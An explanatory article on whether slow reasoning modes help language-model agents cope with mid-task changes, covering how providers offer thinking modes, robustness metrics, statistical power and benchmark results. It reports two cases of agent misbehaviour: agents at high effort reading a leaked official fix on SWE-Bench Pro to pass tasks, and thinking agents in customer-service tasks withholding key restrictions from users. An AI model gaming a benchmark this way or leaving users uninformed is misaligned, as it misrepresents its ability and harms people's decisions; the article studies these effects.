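# Does slow, extended reasoning make language-model agents more robust to changing tasks, and when is it worth the cost?

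## What are the fast and slow thinking modes of a language model?

Many language models can work in a fast or a slow mode. In the fast mode, the model starts writing its answer immediately. In the slow mode, it first writes out its working, sometimes at great length, and then answers. The choice matters a good deal for agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools and read the results until a task ends. An agent may run for hours, and its goal, its tools or the facts may change in that time. Slow thinking costs money and takes time, so developers want to know whether it helps an agent cope with such changes or only raises its score on tasks that don't change.

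### Why reasoning written first can change the answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, including its own output, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run performs a roughly fixed amount of computation, so a model that has to answer immediately can do only a little computation, however hard the question is. If the model writes out intermediate steps first, it runs more times before answering, and the later runs can use what the earlier ones produced.

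Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, gives an example in which Claude is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Claude writes 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. It has therefore already written 21 before it starts its answer. A model in fast mode would have to reach 21 without writing any of those lines. Each line of working becomes input to the answer, so a wrong line can also do harm.

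Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates while it thinks. Providers bill them like other output, and they take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Easy problems use them too. In a sample call in Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a Gemini model solving x² + 4x + 4 = 0 used 886 of the call's 1,525 tokens for thinking. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic returns the raw reasoning, so outside researchers usually have a token count and, at best, a summary.

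Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, define the agent loop formally. At each step, the agent receives an observation, often only a partial view of the world's state, and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Plain-text actions leave the world unchanged, while structured actions, such as tool calls, either fetch information or change something. Reasoning tokens are text, so in this scheme thinking can help an agent only through the actions it picks afterward. The scheme also assumes that the world does not change while the agent thinks, which is often untrue in real environments.

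An agent can think before its first action and again after each tool result. Developers call thinking between tool calls "interleaved" thinking. Recent Claude models do it automatically, but Anthropic notes that the older Claude Haiku 4.5 does not support it. An agent without interleaved thinking may plan at length and then react to every later surprise effectively in fast mode.

The words "fast" and "slow" come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes human thought as the work of two systems. System 1 is quick and automatic, and System 2 is slow and takes effort. The analogy to language models is loose, because a switchable model uses the same network and the same token-by-token procedure in both modes and only runs longer in the slow one. People also tend to engage System 2 when System 1 runs into trouble, whereas a developer often sets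 a model's mode before the task begins. Long reasoning can also be poor reasoning, even when it runs to ten thousand tokens.

### How providers supply the slow mode

In the simplest arrangement, one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) handles both modes, and a marker in the prompt or a field in the request turns thinking on or off. Researchers call such models hybrid, and examples include DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

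Effort settings offer several levels of reasoning rather than just on and off. OpenAI's scale has the values none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though each model accepts only some of them.

A company can also train separate models for fast and slow thinking. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as its ordinary chat model V3, using a large amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Alibaba later released separate Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3. The models in each pair share an architecture and much of their training, but have different weights.

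By late 2026, users could no longer turn thinking off in most of the strongest models. OpenAI rejects the setting "none" for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives low as that model's lowest setting. Anthropic keeps thinking always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Tinfoil, a company that hosts open models, lists the Chinese models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as always reasoning, with max as the default. Google opened its newest model to developers on 10 November 2026 (Google, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers*, 2026). The Gemini entries below describe the previous series.

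| Model | Least thinking a developer can request | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Some; "none" returns an error | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | None | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Always on, at a depth the model adjusts | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No thinking up front, at high effort or below | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off, at high effort or below | Anthropic |
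| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | Google Cloud |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal, which is also the default | Google Cloud |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 | Always on | Tinfoil |

Even at a fixed setting, a model now varies how much it thinks from request to request. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* says that Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, almost always thinks at high effort, and always thinks at max, with no constraint on depth. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that Gemini models also adjust their thinking to the complexity of the request by default. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the thinking levels as relative guidelines rather than strict token guarantees. A run in slow mode can therefore contain steps with no thinking.

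This is a problem for researchers who want a condition with thinking fully off. They have to use an older or smaller model, and not every older model allows it. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* records that OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 had no "none" setting, so GPT-5 still thought a little in its "fast" mode. For many models, the fast mode can only be the lowest available setting, so an experiment compares a little thinking with a lot.

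### What makes a comparison fair

The cleanest test is to run one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) in both modes on the same tasks, changing only the setting. A difference in results then cannot come from one model being better than the other.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, ran this design on five models with 100 short moral dilemmas, sampling each dilemma three times in each mode. The study calls all of its thinking modes "lightweight", but the settings differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a cap of 1,024 thinking tokens, GPT-5.5 was switched from none to medium, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 had a plain on-off flag. Gemini 3 Flash has no off setting, so it was switched from minimal to low. Google Cloud describes minimal as close to a zero thinking budget, so Gemini may still have done some thinking in its fast mode.

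The amount of reasoning labelled "thinking" varied widely between models. Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens per call, GPT-5.5 84, Gemini 532, DeepSeek 912 and Qwen3.5 2,639, about eighty times Claude's figure. Thinking flipped the majority verdict on 9% of dilemmas for Qwen3.5 and on 1% for Claude, but Claude's lower rate may reflect how little it reasoned rather than more stable judgments. Some of the flips could also be chance, since verdicts varied between identical calls on as many as 7 of the 100 dilemmas. Madur therefore trusts the comparison within each model and warns against ranking the models by it. The dilemmas were also only a few sentences long, so they are a poor guide to how many tokens the same settings would use in a long agent task.

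Even with one set of weights, more than the thinking can change:

- **The prompt.** When thinking is active, Anthropic automatically adds a special system prompt, so the two modes do not read quite the same text.
- **Randomness.** Older Claude models do not allow a custom temperature, the setting for how randomly the software picks tokens, while thinking is on. An experimenter who sets it to zero in fast mode has changed two things at once. Madur avoided this by leaving Claude at its default.
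- **Room to answer.** Reasoning counts toward the limit on output. If the limit is too tight, a slow run can end before any answer appears, and a benchmark will mark it wrong. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with.
- **Tool calls.** With thinking off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, Anthropic warns. The call then never runs. An agent can fail this way in fast mode without having reasoned badly about anything.
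- **Old reasoning.** OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 drop the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, and the GPT-5.6 models keep it. If a user changes the goal in a new message, one slow-mode agent still has its old plan in view and another does not.

Services that pass requests to a model can also change the requested reasoning effort. Vercel's gateway, for example, passes requests to many providers and has a shared effort setting. For Gemini 3 models, that setting maps low to low and every other level to high, so a researcher who requests medium gets high.

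A larger problem with comparing siblings is that the comparison can't isolate the effect of thinking. R1 differs from V3 in whether it reasons before answering, but also in everything else its extra training taught it, and the same goes for the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3. If R1 handles some disturbance better, the cause may be the thinking, the training, or both. Sibling comparisons are still useful because a developer might really have to choose between the two models.

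### Reasoning that continues with thinking off

Hybrid models may not fully solve this problem. They use the same weights for both modes, but the fast mode may go on reasoning inside its visible answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, measured how much it does so by running Qwen3-8B on three benchmarks: MATH500 (500 competition problems), AIME24 (a harder mathematics contest) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Their baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an earlier model with no thinking mode.

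On AIME24, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens per answer with thinking off and 11,395 with thinking on, so the fast mode still wrote more than a third as much as the slow one. The older model averaged 1,729. The researchers also counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which tend to mark a model checking its work or changing its approach. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B produced 646 of these words across its MATH500 answers, 184 on AIME24 and 616 on GPQA, while the older model produced none.

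With thinking on, the MATH500 count was 83,703, so the fast-mode count was less than 1% of that. A second model, used as a judge, found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of fast-mode answers from three sizes of Qwen3. But the sample prompt in the paper includes an instruction to reason step by step, which would lead almost any model to show some working, and the judge did not grade the older model for comparison. The older model is also a generation behind, so part of the gap in length may not be due to hybrid training. The effect does not seem limited to Qwen. Google Cloud warns that reasoning-style text may remain in the output of Gemini 2.5 Flash when a developer sets its thinking budget to zero.

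A second experiment removes the generation gap. Wang and colleagues trained three models from the same base, Qwen2.5-7B, each on 80,000 mathematics examples. One was trained only on long reasoning, one only on direct solutions, and the hybrid on a mixture of both. Their MATH500 scores were as follows.

| Model and mode | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | "Wait" and similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
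| Reasoning only, slow | 86.66% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Hybrid, slow | 86.12% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Hybrid, fast | 77.42% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Direct solutions only, fast | 53.10% | 430 | 0 |

Slow thinking appears to add about 9 percentage points in the hybrid model, and about 34 in a comparison of the two single-mode models, which are closely matched. The 9-point figure probably underestimates what reasoning contributes, because the hybrid's fast mode still reasoned for about 3,000 tokens. The 34-point figure probably overestimates it, because it also includes any effect of different training data. The reasoning-only model learned from DeepSeek-R1's examples, while the direct solutions came from a different collection.

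How much reasoning leaks into the fast mode also depends heavily on the benchmark and the training data. On AIME24, the same hybrid averaged only 854 tokens in fast mode, with a single "wait". Another hybrid in the paper, trained additionally on 80,000 mixed examples, scores 63.16% on MATH500 in fast mode with 1,086 tokens per answer, well below the figures in the table.

Wang and colleagues then tried to stop reasoning from leaking into the fast mode. They trained on reasoning first, then on the mixture, and used 140,000 examples. Compared with the second hybrid, fast-mode answers on MATH500 shrank from 1,086 tokens to 586, and the marker words fell from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63%, so the extra text on that benchmark seems to have been unnecessary. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, the new training cut fast-mode answers from 2,014 tokens to 957, but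 accuracy fell from 80.97% to 60.61%. The leaked reasoning had probably contributed a good part of the earlier score. Counting only the tokens inside the official thinking block would miss all of this reasoning, so total output length is the safer measure of how much a fast mode thinks.

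## What counts as a change in the task, and how is robustness to it measured?

Researchers who compare how the fast and slow modes cope with change differ on what counts as a change and how to score the resulting loss in performance. The choice of score can decide which mode looks more robust.

### Kinds of change

A mid-task change is one that happens after the agent has started work. It can affect the goal, the tools, the agent's environment, or whether what the agent has already learned is still valid. Suppose an agent is arranging a Friday dinner for six people.

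| Aspect | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Goal | The host decides to hold a lunch instead |
| | Tool or interface | The booking site starts to require a deposit |
| | State of the world | Another party takes the last table for six |
| | Validity of earlier evidence | The menu the agent read belongs to another branch of the restaurant |
| Whether the agent is told | Announced | The restaurant writes to say that it will be closed |
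| | Unannounced | The restaurant changes the hours on its web page and tells nobody |
| When it comes | Between actions | The host writes after the agent has searched and before it books |
| | During a stretch of thinking | The table goes while the model is still comparing menus |
| | Continuously | Traffic keeps altering the travel times |

The kinds overlap. When the last table is taken, the agent's list of free tables also becomes out of date. But evidence can mislead the agent even when the world hasn't changed, as with the menu from the wrong branch. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 12 families of change and separates changes in the world from problems with evidence. Seven families alter the code, its dependencies, the running processes or the tools. Three concern the goal, and two concern evidence that is stale or about the wrong request, branch or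 session. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides changes to the environment more finely, into changes in rules, the location of resources, permissions, availability, the tools that can complete an operation, and mixtures of these. The changes happen without notice between tasks in a long series, while the agent carries its notes from one task to the next.

Huang, Li and colleagues use only changes that can spoil an otherwise successful run if the agent ignores them, and that leave at least one way to finish the task. Other changes wouldn't make a fair test, because an agent can safely ignore an irrelevant change and no agent can complete a task that has become impossible.

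An agent has to notice a hidden change before it can deal with it. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) separates these two difficulties by giving agents three versions of each command-line task. The first is unchanged. The second contains a hidden change that breaks an assumption behind a successful solution, for example by making a folder read-only. The third contains the same change, but the instructions mention it without saying what to do about it. The disclosure gain is the success rate with the change disclosed minus the rate with it hidden.

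Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks normally, 50% with a hidden change and 70% with a disclosed one. Disclosure then recovers 20 of the 30 lost points. Those 20 points may not all come from noticing the change, because an agent that knows about it from the start can also plan around it. The changes in these tasks are in place before the agent begins, and the agent discovers them midway, so the tasks don't test whether it will discard evidence that used to be correct.

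To measure failures caused by the time an agent spends thinking, researchers need a clock that keeps running while the model thinks. Huang, Li and colleagues introduce each change after a set number of actions, so the agent meets it at the same point however long it thinks. In *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents do city and travel tasks in which traffic, weather and opening hours follow their own schedule. But the virtual clock advances with the agent's actions, so the agent may think for a long time without the clock moving.

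### Drop, retention and final success

Static success is the share of tasks an agent completes when nothing changes, and success under change is the share it completes when something does. Two simple measures combine them:

absolute drop = static success − success under change

retention = success under change ÷ static success

Singh and colleagues call the absolute drop the "adaptation gap". Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use retention as their robustness score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, but they cap it at 1, so an agent that does better under altered conditions scores the same as one whose performance doesn't change.

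The two measures can disagree about which mode is more robust, as these invented figures show.

| Measure | Fast mode | Slow mode | Better mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static success | 40% | 60% | Slow |
| Success under change | 24% | 36% | Slow |
| Absolute drop | 16 points | 24 points | Fast |
| Retention | 60% | 60% | Neither |

The slow mode's success rate falls by more percentage points, but it keeps the same share of its successes as the fast mode and still completes more tasks. It is therefore less robust, equally robust or more robust, depending on the measure. The relative increase in failures also favors the fast mode, whose failure rate rises by about a quarter, from 60% to 76%. The slow mode's failure rate rises by 60%, from 40% to 64%.

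The absolute drop tends to make capable agents look less robust, since an agent that completes only 10% of unchanged tasks can't lose more than 10 points. Singh and colleagues warn that their gap depends on success on unchanged tasks for this reason, and they interpret it alongside both success rates. Retention adjusts for the starting level but becomes unstable when that level is low. If an agent completes 5 of 100 unchanged tasks, one extra success under change raises its retention by 20 percentage points.

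Real results can follow the same pattern. Singh and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B on ordinary terminal tasks with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Static success rose from 36.3% to 56.9%, and success under change rose from 7.1% to 11.1%. The drop therefore grew from 29.2 points to 45.8, but retention stayed at about 20%. Training with another method, ECHO, raised the two success rates to 68.7% and 26.3%. The drop was again larger than before training, at 42.4 points, but retention almost doubled to 38%. The paper concludes that generic training doesn't narrow the gap, which is true of the absolute drop, but ECHO clearly improved retention.

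### Runs that start from the same saved state

Retention compares two totals, so it doesn't show what happened to individual tasks. The fast mode in the example completes 40 of 100 tasks without the change and 24 with it. All 24 may be among those 40, or perhaps only 15 are and the other 9 are tasks it failed without the change.

Huang, Li and colleagues deal with this by continuing one run in two ways. An agent works up to a set point, where the researchers save its history, files, tools and settings. They then restore the saved state twice, let one continuation proceed unchanged and introduce the change in the other. Let C be 1 if the unchanged continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let S be the same for the changed one. Then

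R = C × S

equals 1 only if both continuations succeed. The average of R is paired success, and

conditional retention = sum of R ÷ sum of C

is the share of unchanged successes that also succeed under change. If 15 of the fast mode's 40 successes survive, its paired success is 15% and its conditional retention is 37.5%, well below its plain retention of 60%. The published formulas also weight the runs so that each family of change counts equally.

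The benchmark's main score, the Paired Success Rate, also credits tasks that the agent completes before the change arrives. This could distort a comparison of modes, because a mode that needs fewer actions will finish more tasks before the change. Conditional retention does not credit these tasks.

Matched continuations are better evidence than separate runs because everything before the saved point is the same. In separate runs, an agent may make a mistake before the change occurs, and the resulting failure will look like an effect of the change. Suppose an agent succeeds on every task half the time, by luck, and the change doesn't affect it at all. Two separate runs will both succeed a quarter of the time, so conditional retention will be 50%, as if the change had destroyed half the agent's successes. If all the luck comes before the saved point, matched continuations give the correct figure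 of 100%.

Luck usually still affects the outcome after that point because the model picks tokens at random, and Huang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control for this. Running the unchanged continuation a second time would show how often two identical continuations end differently. Zhou and colleagues report a related measure, the share of successes in a static world that become failures when the world changes. Their static and changing runs begin from the same world but are separate from the first action, so luck affects this measure more.

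Even with saved states, the fast and slow modes would each take their own steps to reach the saved point. An experimenter could instead give both modes the same half-finished run, which would isolate the effect of thinking done after the change. But at least one mode would then be continuing work it hadn't started.

### Recovery time

An agent may eventually succeed but still keep a customer waiting. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures this delay on 315 customer-service tasks in banking, air travel and retail. A simulated customer works through a list of goals. In one banking task, the customer proves their identity, looks through recent transactions and then disputes a charge. After each change of goal, the researchers count how many turns the agent takes to acknowledge the new goal, to call a relevant tool and to achieve the goal. If the customer changes goal at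 turn 10 and the agent does these things at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

An agent counts as having recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. It doesn't have to achieve the goal, so an agent can have a high recovery rate by agreeing to new goals and then doing little. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of goal changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, but Claude had the higher task score (69.9% against 59.5%), which gives partial credit. If the event that marks recovery never happens, Rana and colleagues treat the recovery time as infinite. Any finite average has to leave these cases out, so an agent may have a longer average just because it gives up less often.

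Measuring recovery in turns is a bigger problem for comparing thinking modes, because an agent that thinks for two minutes before acknowledging the new goal scores the same as one that replies at once. The comparison should therefore also include recovery times in seconds. The simulated customers also often signal the new goal explicitly, so the benchmark mostly measures responses to announced changes.

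Huang, Guo and colleagues measure recovery in tasks and examine the agent's saved notes. Their score is

100 × (L − k + 1) ÷ L

where L is the number of tasks from the change to the next one, or to the end of the series. The agent reaches k at the first task after which its notes contain all the new facts and still contain the old ones that it had right and that remain true. An agent that gets there on the third of eight tasks scores 75. One that never does scores 0, so failures stay in the average.

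Each measure suits a different practical question.

| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which mode will finish more jobs? | Success under change, averaged with static success if only some jobs change |
| How many more failures will a change cause? | Absolute drop |
| How much of a mode's ability survives, whatever its starting level? | Retention |
| Will a job that is going well survive a change? | Conditional retention |
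| Would it help to tell the agent about changes? | Disclosure gain |
| How long will a user wait for the agent to adjust? | Recovery time |

In the invented example, the slow mode completes more jobs than the fast mode no matter how many of the jobs change. If half of them change, the slow mode completes 48% and the fast mode 32%.

### Why claims about robustness need larger samples

Slow thinking raises accuracy if the slow mode's success rate is higher than the fast mode's. Whether it makes an agent more robust depends on how the gap between the two modes differs with and without the task change, which statisticians call an interaction. In the example, the slow mode leads by 20 points without the change and by 12 points with it, so the interaction is 12 − 20 = −8 points. If the success rates are compared as ratios instead, there is no interaction, because both modes keep 60% of their original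 success rate. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, note that in medical trials testing two treatments at once, having no interaction on one scale implies having one on another. A claim that slow thinking makes agents more robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale used.

An interaction is also harder to detect, because it combines the random errors of four success rates instead of two. In a balanced experiment with N subjects and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is 2σ/√N for the average effect of a treatment and 4σ/√N for the interaction, according to Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An experimenter needs four times the sample to estimate the interaction with the same precision, and 16 times to detect one that is half as large as the main effect.

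If every run in the example is independent, it takes about 190 runs in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the slow mode's 20-point lead on unchanged tasks. It takes about 4,400 to have the same chance of detecting the 8-point difference between the two modes' drops. Equal retention is also hard to establish. With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, measured retention of 60% for both modes is compatible with a true difference of about 30 percentage points in either direction.

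Testing each mode's drop separately can also mislead. With 50 runs per condition, the slow mode's 24-point drop would be statistically significant and the fast mode's 16-point drop would not. A reader might conclude that the change hurts only the slow mode, even though the 8-point difference between the drops has a standard error of about 13 points.

The required sample size also depends on the shape of the interaction, according to *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a guide for psychologists. If the slow mode did better without the change but worse with it, the interaction would be larger than the slow mode's original lead and fairly easy to detect. Detecting a lead that only shrinks, as in the example, takes many more runs.

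Researchers need fewer tasks if they run both modes on the same ones. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing the differences question by question rather than comparing overall averages. A hard task tends to be hard for both modes, and this shared difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the variation between a model's own attempts is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so experimenters can detect differences several times smaller by averaging over repeated attempts at each task.

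## What does slow thinking gain, cost and sometimes spoil when nothing changes?

Retention depends on static success, so a comparison of the two modes has to start with tasks that don't change. Slow thinking usually raises an agent's success rate on these tasks, but the gain ranges from nothing to more than 25 percentage points, and some agents do worse when they think more.

### A small average gain for several times the output

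*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) reports accuracy and output length for two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, each run in fast and thinking modes on seven benchmarks of multi-turn conversation. In fast mode, Gemma averaged 344 output tokens and Qwen 372. Thinking multiplied Gemma's output by 3.7 and Qwen's by 5.5, and raised each model's average score by about one point.

| Benchmark | Gemma, fast | Gemma, slow | Qwen, fast | Qwen, slow |
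|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of long conversations | 66.4 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| Mathematics | 73.1 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 78.0 |
| Coding | 44.9 | 45.8 | 26.4 | 22.1 |
| General chat | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Personalization | 79.3 | 79.5 | 65.4 | 72.5 |
| Following instructions | 75.0 | 73.5 | 67.2 | 51.5 |
| Safety | 51.6 | 55.2 | 61.3 | 76.1 |
| **Average** | 69.0 | 70.2 | 65.3 | 66.3 |

Qwen's average hides large changes that nearly cancel out. It gained almost 15 points on safety and lost almost 16 on following instructions.

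Part of that loss may come from the limit on output. The researchers allowed 4,096 tokens per turn in slow mode and, on every benchmark except the coding one, 1,024 in fast mode. Long reasoning may have used up even the larger limit and cut off some answers. Each conversation gets the score of its worst turn, so one truncated answer can ruin the whole score. The researchers also tested five other models in slow mode with a limit of only 1,024 tokens on the same benchmark. Four of them scored below 35% on following instructions, while every model in fast mode scored at least 65%. Truncation would produce this pattern, although the paper doesn't report how often it happened.

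### Agents at different effort levels

These models only had to converse. The first large comparison for agents, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. It tested three of the models at two reasoning settings: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 at none and high, and o4-mini at low and high. Higher effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is a stronger claim, because "failed to improve" also covers ties. All three models are more than a year old, and results for newer ones are generally better.

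*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on mathematics, science questions, terminal tasks and software repairs. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks in total but failed some they had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort but 73 at xhigh, gaining five and losing eight. Each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest.

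Each agent task ran only once at each setting, so some of the reversals will be luck, and they don't show that thinking spoiled those particular tasks. In a further test with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found reversals at about the rate expected by chance.

Some of the apparent gain from effort may come from finding the answer rather than solving the problem. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, the saved history of the code can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models did worse on the corrected version at their highest effort setting. A benchmark with this kind of leak will exaggerate the value of thinking, because a slow agent is more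 likely to look for the answer.

Higher effort made these models much more expensive to run even on tasks they could solve at any setting, although providers describe thinking as adapting to the difficulty of a request. Between low and xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, the average cost of such tasks rose 2.5-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol and threefold for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase for any model and benchmark was 42-fold. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget the model draws on as needed.

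### Tests that are too easy to show a gain

Several other studies found the same success rate at every setting, but on tasks the model could already solve with little or no thinking. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models control a robot arm directly by writing programs and revising them in response to the results. One task was to assemble two pairs of parts after watching a video. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all five trials at each of three effort levels.

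| Effort | Successes | Average time | Average tokens | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 5 | 9.9 minutes | 3.69 million | $4.79 |
| Medium | 5 of 5 | 9.2 minutes | 3.03 million | $4.09 |
| High | 5 of 5 | 9.2 minutes | 3.30 million | $4.47 |

Low effort used the most tokens on average, but its five trials ranged from 1.4 million to 7.7 million, so the ranking of effort levels by token use means little. The success rates could also differ despite five successes out of five, because an agent with a true success rate of 55% would get that result about one time in twenty. On a harder version with four pairs of parts, Astra succeeded in eight of ten trials at high effort. That version might have revealed a difference between effort levels, but the researchers compared them only on the easier one.

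The manufacturing study has the same weakness. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions about batches of ultrasonic welds, such as which of eight welding cycles had the most worn tool. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered correctly in all six attempts with thinking off and all six with it on. Opus was set to think at high effort but spent no reasoning tokens in any of its twelve runs, so its results don't show what slow thinking does. Sonnet spent 200 to 600 reasoning tokens per task. In some runs it also checked more, making 24 tool calls on one task instead of 17. The paper recommends testing thinking on tasks that agents don't already solve.

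*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on a computer-aided design task. The task was chosen because the model had scored 29 out of 31 on it, which seemed to leave room for improvement, but the two missing points were due to faults in the study's own scoring software. After the researchers fixed those faults, all five levels scored 31, though the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

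### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made famous the idea that thinking helps only on problems of medium difficulty. The researchers gave models steadily larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its faster V3. The fast models did as well or better on small puzzles, with fewer tokens, while the slow models did better on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely on large puzzles, which the researchers took as evidence of a basic limit on such models' reasoning.

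The best-known reply, by Alex Lawsen, disputed the result for large puzzles. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. A model that must write out every move will run out of output tokens whether or not it can work out the solution. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models did much better when Lawsen asked them for a short program to generate the Hanoi moves.

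The reply doesn't affect the results for small and medium puzzles. Those results fit the agent studies fairly well, since a model that already succeeds without thinking has nothing to gain from thinking. The dispute is now mostly of historical interest, but its lesson about output limits still applies, as the instruction-following scores in *UniDial-EvalKit* suggest.

### How thinking can make an agent tell users less

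A customer-service agent has to choose the right actions and also tell people what they need to know to make their own decisions. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, studied how thinking affects this with seven models and three sets of tasks, all of which have a simulated user who talks to the agent. Two sets, on retail orders and airline bookings, come from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The third, on using a phone, comes from the benchmark ToolSandbox.

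The researchers made agents think either by requiring a call to a "think" function before every reply or tool call, or by prompting them to write out a thought before each action. Both methods differ from switching on a model's built-in slow mode. GPT-5, for example, always reasons a little, so for that model the study measures the effect of an extra thinking step.

The think-function test covered six of the models, and the table gives their scores without the function and then with it. The retail and airline scores are the percentage of tasks completed, and the phone score measures how closely the agent's actions match a reference sequence.

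| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 → 73.2 | 50.0 → 42.0 | 67.3 → 61.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.0 → 68.1 | 58.0 → 52.0 | 69.2 → 68.9 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 → 57.9 | 44.0 → 42.0 | 66.5 → 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8 → 37.4 | 58.0 → 20.0 | 48.0 → 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0 → 66.4 | 54.2 → 58.0 | 69.4 → 69.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0 → 53.9 | 34.0 → 18.0 | 67.9 → 67.4 |

Scores fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Many of the drops are small, and the airline set has only 50 tasks, so two points there is a single task. (Two of the drops that the paper states don't match its scores. It gives 37 points for Gemini on retail and 14 for gpt-oss-120b on airline.)

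To explain the drops, Li and colleagues looked at what the agents told users. Most models wrote fewer long replies when they had to think. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the number of replies with at least 150 tokens fell from 1.24 to 0.40 per conversation. The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to split the replies into single statements and label each one as giving information or asking the user for something. Nearly every model gave less information when it had to think. To check the labels, a person labeled 20 DeepSeek conversations and counted 47.1 informative statements per conversation without thinking and 37.8 with it. GPT-4.1's counts for the same conversations were 47.8 and 32.5, so the decline was real in this sample, but the automatic labels made it look larger.

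One retail conversation shows how this can cause failure. A customer wanted to return several items and to cancel a garden hose, but only if she could keep the rest of the order it was in. The shop could only cancel the whole order. The agent without the thinking step told her this, and she decided to keep the order. The thinking agent planned the returns and the cancellation, then asked her to confirm both without mentioning the restriction. She agreed, and the task failed. In an airline conversation, the thinking agent offered a customer new nonstop flights in both directions without telling him that his return flight was already nonstop, and he changed it unnecessarily. The researchers chose such conversations because the thinking agent had failed where the other had succeeded, so these examples don't show how common the problem is.

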